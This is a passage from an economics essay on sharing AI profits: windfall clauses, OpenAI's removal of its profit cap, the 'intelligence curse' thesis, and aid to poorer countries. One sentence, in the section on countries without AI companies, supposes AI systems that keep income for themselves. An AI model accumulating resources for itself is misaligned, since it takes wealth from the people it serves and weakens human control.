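Yearly cash payments can include children and immigrants more easily than share schemes can, because each payment goes to whoever is in the country that year. If every citizen received shares once, people who were born or arrived later would have none. To include them, the fund would have to issue new shares each year, which would dilute everyone else's, or take back the shares of people who died.

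### Promises to give away extreme profits

Under a windfall clause, an AI company promises in advance to give away part of its profits if they ever become extraordinarily large. Suppose a company promised half of any profit above 1% of American GDP. It would owe nothing on the first $290 billion of annual profit at today's GDP. If its profits reached 5% of GDP, it would give away 2% of GDP.

That would count as government spending only if the government paid it out. The spending share would stay the same if the company gave the money to a foundation that sent it to households, but would rise by two percentage points if the company gave it to the Treasury and Congress sent out cheques.

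Such a promise costs a company almost nothing to make, because the profits are so unlikely. But it is weak protection, because the company has a strong incentive to get out of it once the profits look likely. OpenAI, for example, at first limited what its investors could earn, and anything above the limit was to go to its non-profit parent for the benefit of humanity. Drago and Laine (2025) pointed out in *The Intelligence Curse* that the company was already working to remove the limit. The reorganisation OpenAI finished in October 2025 removed it and left the non-profit with about 26% of the shares instead.

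The charity's stake may still be worth a lot, and whatever the charity gives away stays outside every government's budget unless a government receives it. But a quarter of the profits could be far less than everything above a ceiling, which was the original promise. If OpenAI did come to earn a large part of the world's income, it would have given away most of that income under the original promise.

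Korinek and Lockwood group windfall clauses with citizen shareholding as private ways to share wealth, but windfall clauses are much harder to enforce. A shareholder can sue for her dividend, while the public can't easily sue over a voluntary promise unless the company has written it into a contract that somebody has both the right and the money to enforce.

### Why a state would share at all

Each of these schemes needs a government willing to set it up, or at least to enforce it. Drago and Laine doubt that governments will stay willing. They argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people today because people's work brings in taxes and profits, and because people can threaten those in power through elections or revolt. A state that needs engineers and nurses will pay for schools and hospitals, because it gets the money back from a more productive population. Once AI can do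 the work, that return disappears, and a state that lives off taxes on AI companies can let its schools decay without losing revenue. Drago and Laine call this loss of incentive the intelligence curse.

The term "intelligence curse" comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to be poorer and worse governed than expected. The Democratic Republic of Congo has an estimated $24 trillion of untapped minerals, but nearly three-quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Drago and Laine expect AI to be worse than oil, because oil runs out and needs people to pump and guard it.

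Jean-Paul Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, had reached a similar conclusion a few months earlier in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025). He argues that European elites gave up wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries because they feared riots and strikes and needed workers to run their factories. With capable AI and robots, elites would no longer need workers, and surveillance would make revolt harder. In his view, they would then have no reason to pay for a universal basic income, and might also dismantle public schooling, health care and pensions. He presents this as an unlikely but catastrophic outcome.

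Carvalho gives the example of a rich family that owns a car factory. The family now sells cars, hires cooks and gardeners with the proceeds, and pays tax at nearly every step. If it converted the factory to make robots that grew its food and cleaned its house, there would be no sales or wages to tax, and GDP would exclude most of what the family consumed. Government spending and GDP would both shrink, and the ratio of one to the other would mean very little.

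Both versions put too much weight on work. People over 65 mostly don't work, yet they receive the largest transfers in most rich democracies. France spends nearly 14% of GDP on their pensions without expecting an economic return. Pensioners vote, and younger people expect to be old one day. Voting alone can evidently sustain very large transfers to people who aren't needed as workers. British poor relief fits this too, since Parliament cut it hardest when most working men had no vote.

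Drago and Laine would answer that votes count only as long as those in power respect them. They accept that countries can escape the resource curse, citing Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil but those with fairly strong democracies did not. Norway is the usual example, and Drago and Laine stress that it had a stable democracy and an honest civil service long before it had oil. They think few countries could copy it. But the countries most likely to receive an AI windfall first include several long-established democracies, and the evidence from oil is more encouraging for those democracies than Drago and Laine allow.

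Autocracies have sometimes shared windfalls too. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, a little over $8,000 a year, and each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Eibl and Hertog, who compared the two countries, attribute the difference to the threat of revolt, which pushed rulers like Oman's to buy support with welfare. Drago and Laine don't find that reassuring, because a ruler with AI surveillance and armed drones would have less to fear and could take back what he had given.

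The argument depends on whether AI, unlike oil, replaces soldiers, police and officials as well as workers. A government that no longer needed taxpayers but still depended on human police and civil servants would have to keep the support of much of the population. If machines did those jobs too, the record of oil states would no longer be much of a guide, and the pessimists' case would be much stronger.

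Well before that, a democracy could become dependent on a few companies. Carvalho expects governments to strike a deal with the AI industry to replace lost income tax, giving the industry a say over how the money is spent. Dorrell's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* raises the same worry about a basic income that depends on taxing technology companies. Drago and Laine suggest watching where revenue comes from. Taxes on companies made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while Saudi Arabia gets about 75% from oil. Ireland gets more than a fifth from corporation tax, and its voters haven't lost control of the budget. But most Irish adults still have jobs, so Ireland is only a partial test of the theory.

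People may also resist before they lose their leverage. Dorrell describes how American dockworkers won protection against fully automated equipment, and how screenwriters won limits on AI after striking for nearly five months. Strikes work only while employers need the strikers. If the theory of the curse is even partly right, people should bargain for a share of the capital while their work still matters, and prefer shares they own to a payment that a later parliament can cut.

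Carvalho's remedies include stricter competition policy and choosing some legislators by lot, as ancient Athens chose its councils. These legislators would take office owing nothing to the AI industry, because they wouldn't need anyone to fund or nominate them. Lobbyists could still try to influence them afterwards, and any legislature matters only if the people who control the machines obey it.

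### Countries without AI companies

Most of the world's people live in countries that may own very little of the AI industry. Sanders's bill would pay only Americans. Growiec and colleagues observe that inequality within other countries would be the same whether the income from AI went to foreigners or to AI systems that kept it for themselves.

A country could tax the foreign companies, but Carvalho points out that they could shift their profits to tax havens, for example by charging local subsidiaries large fees for software. Garman's scheme for shares is one way round this, because it would base each company's contribution on its sales in the country, which are harder to move than profits.

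Carvalho would rather see other democracies build their own AI systems. He argues that this would protect their tax base and bargaining power, and would even help the United States by keeping its allies strong. Denmark, France, Japan and others have started to build the computing capacity. The plan suits countries that can afford to keep up with the leaders, but it offers little to poorer countries such as Malawi or Nepal.

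Buying shares in AI companies is cheaper than building a rival. Norway's oil fund already owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, including large stakes in American technology companies. When a government spends foreign dividends, its spending rises relative to GDP, because the dividends add to national income but not to GDP. Suppose a country's GDP stayed at 100 while its public fund earned 60 a year from AI companies abroad and paid it all out to citizens. Government spending would rise by 60% of GDP without any new tax. If citizens held the same shares themselves, the spending share would not change.

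The poorest countries have no money to buy shares, so they would depend on gifts. Even small gifts could raise their incomes substantially. In the tenfold economy, 1% of American GDP would be about $2.9 trillion, nearly fourteen times what rich donor countries gave in official aid in 2024. Divided among everyone outside the United States, it would come to about $370 per person each year. In a country with an average income of $1,000, that would raise incomes by more than a third.

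The American spending share would rise by one percentage point. The poor country's share would rise by up to 37 points if its government handed out the money, but would not change if a foundation sent the money straight to people's phones.

The intelligence curse argument is most convincing for foreigners, who can't vote in American elections and whose labour American companies would no longer need. The United States gave only about 0.2% of its national income in official aid in 2024, and it made deep cuts the following year. Under a windfall clause, a company could promise money to people in any country without needing voters' support, but the promise would have to be one the company could not take back.
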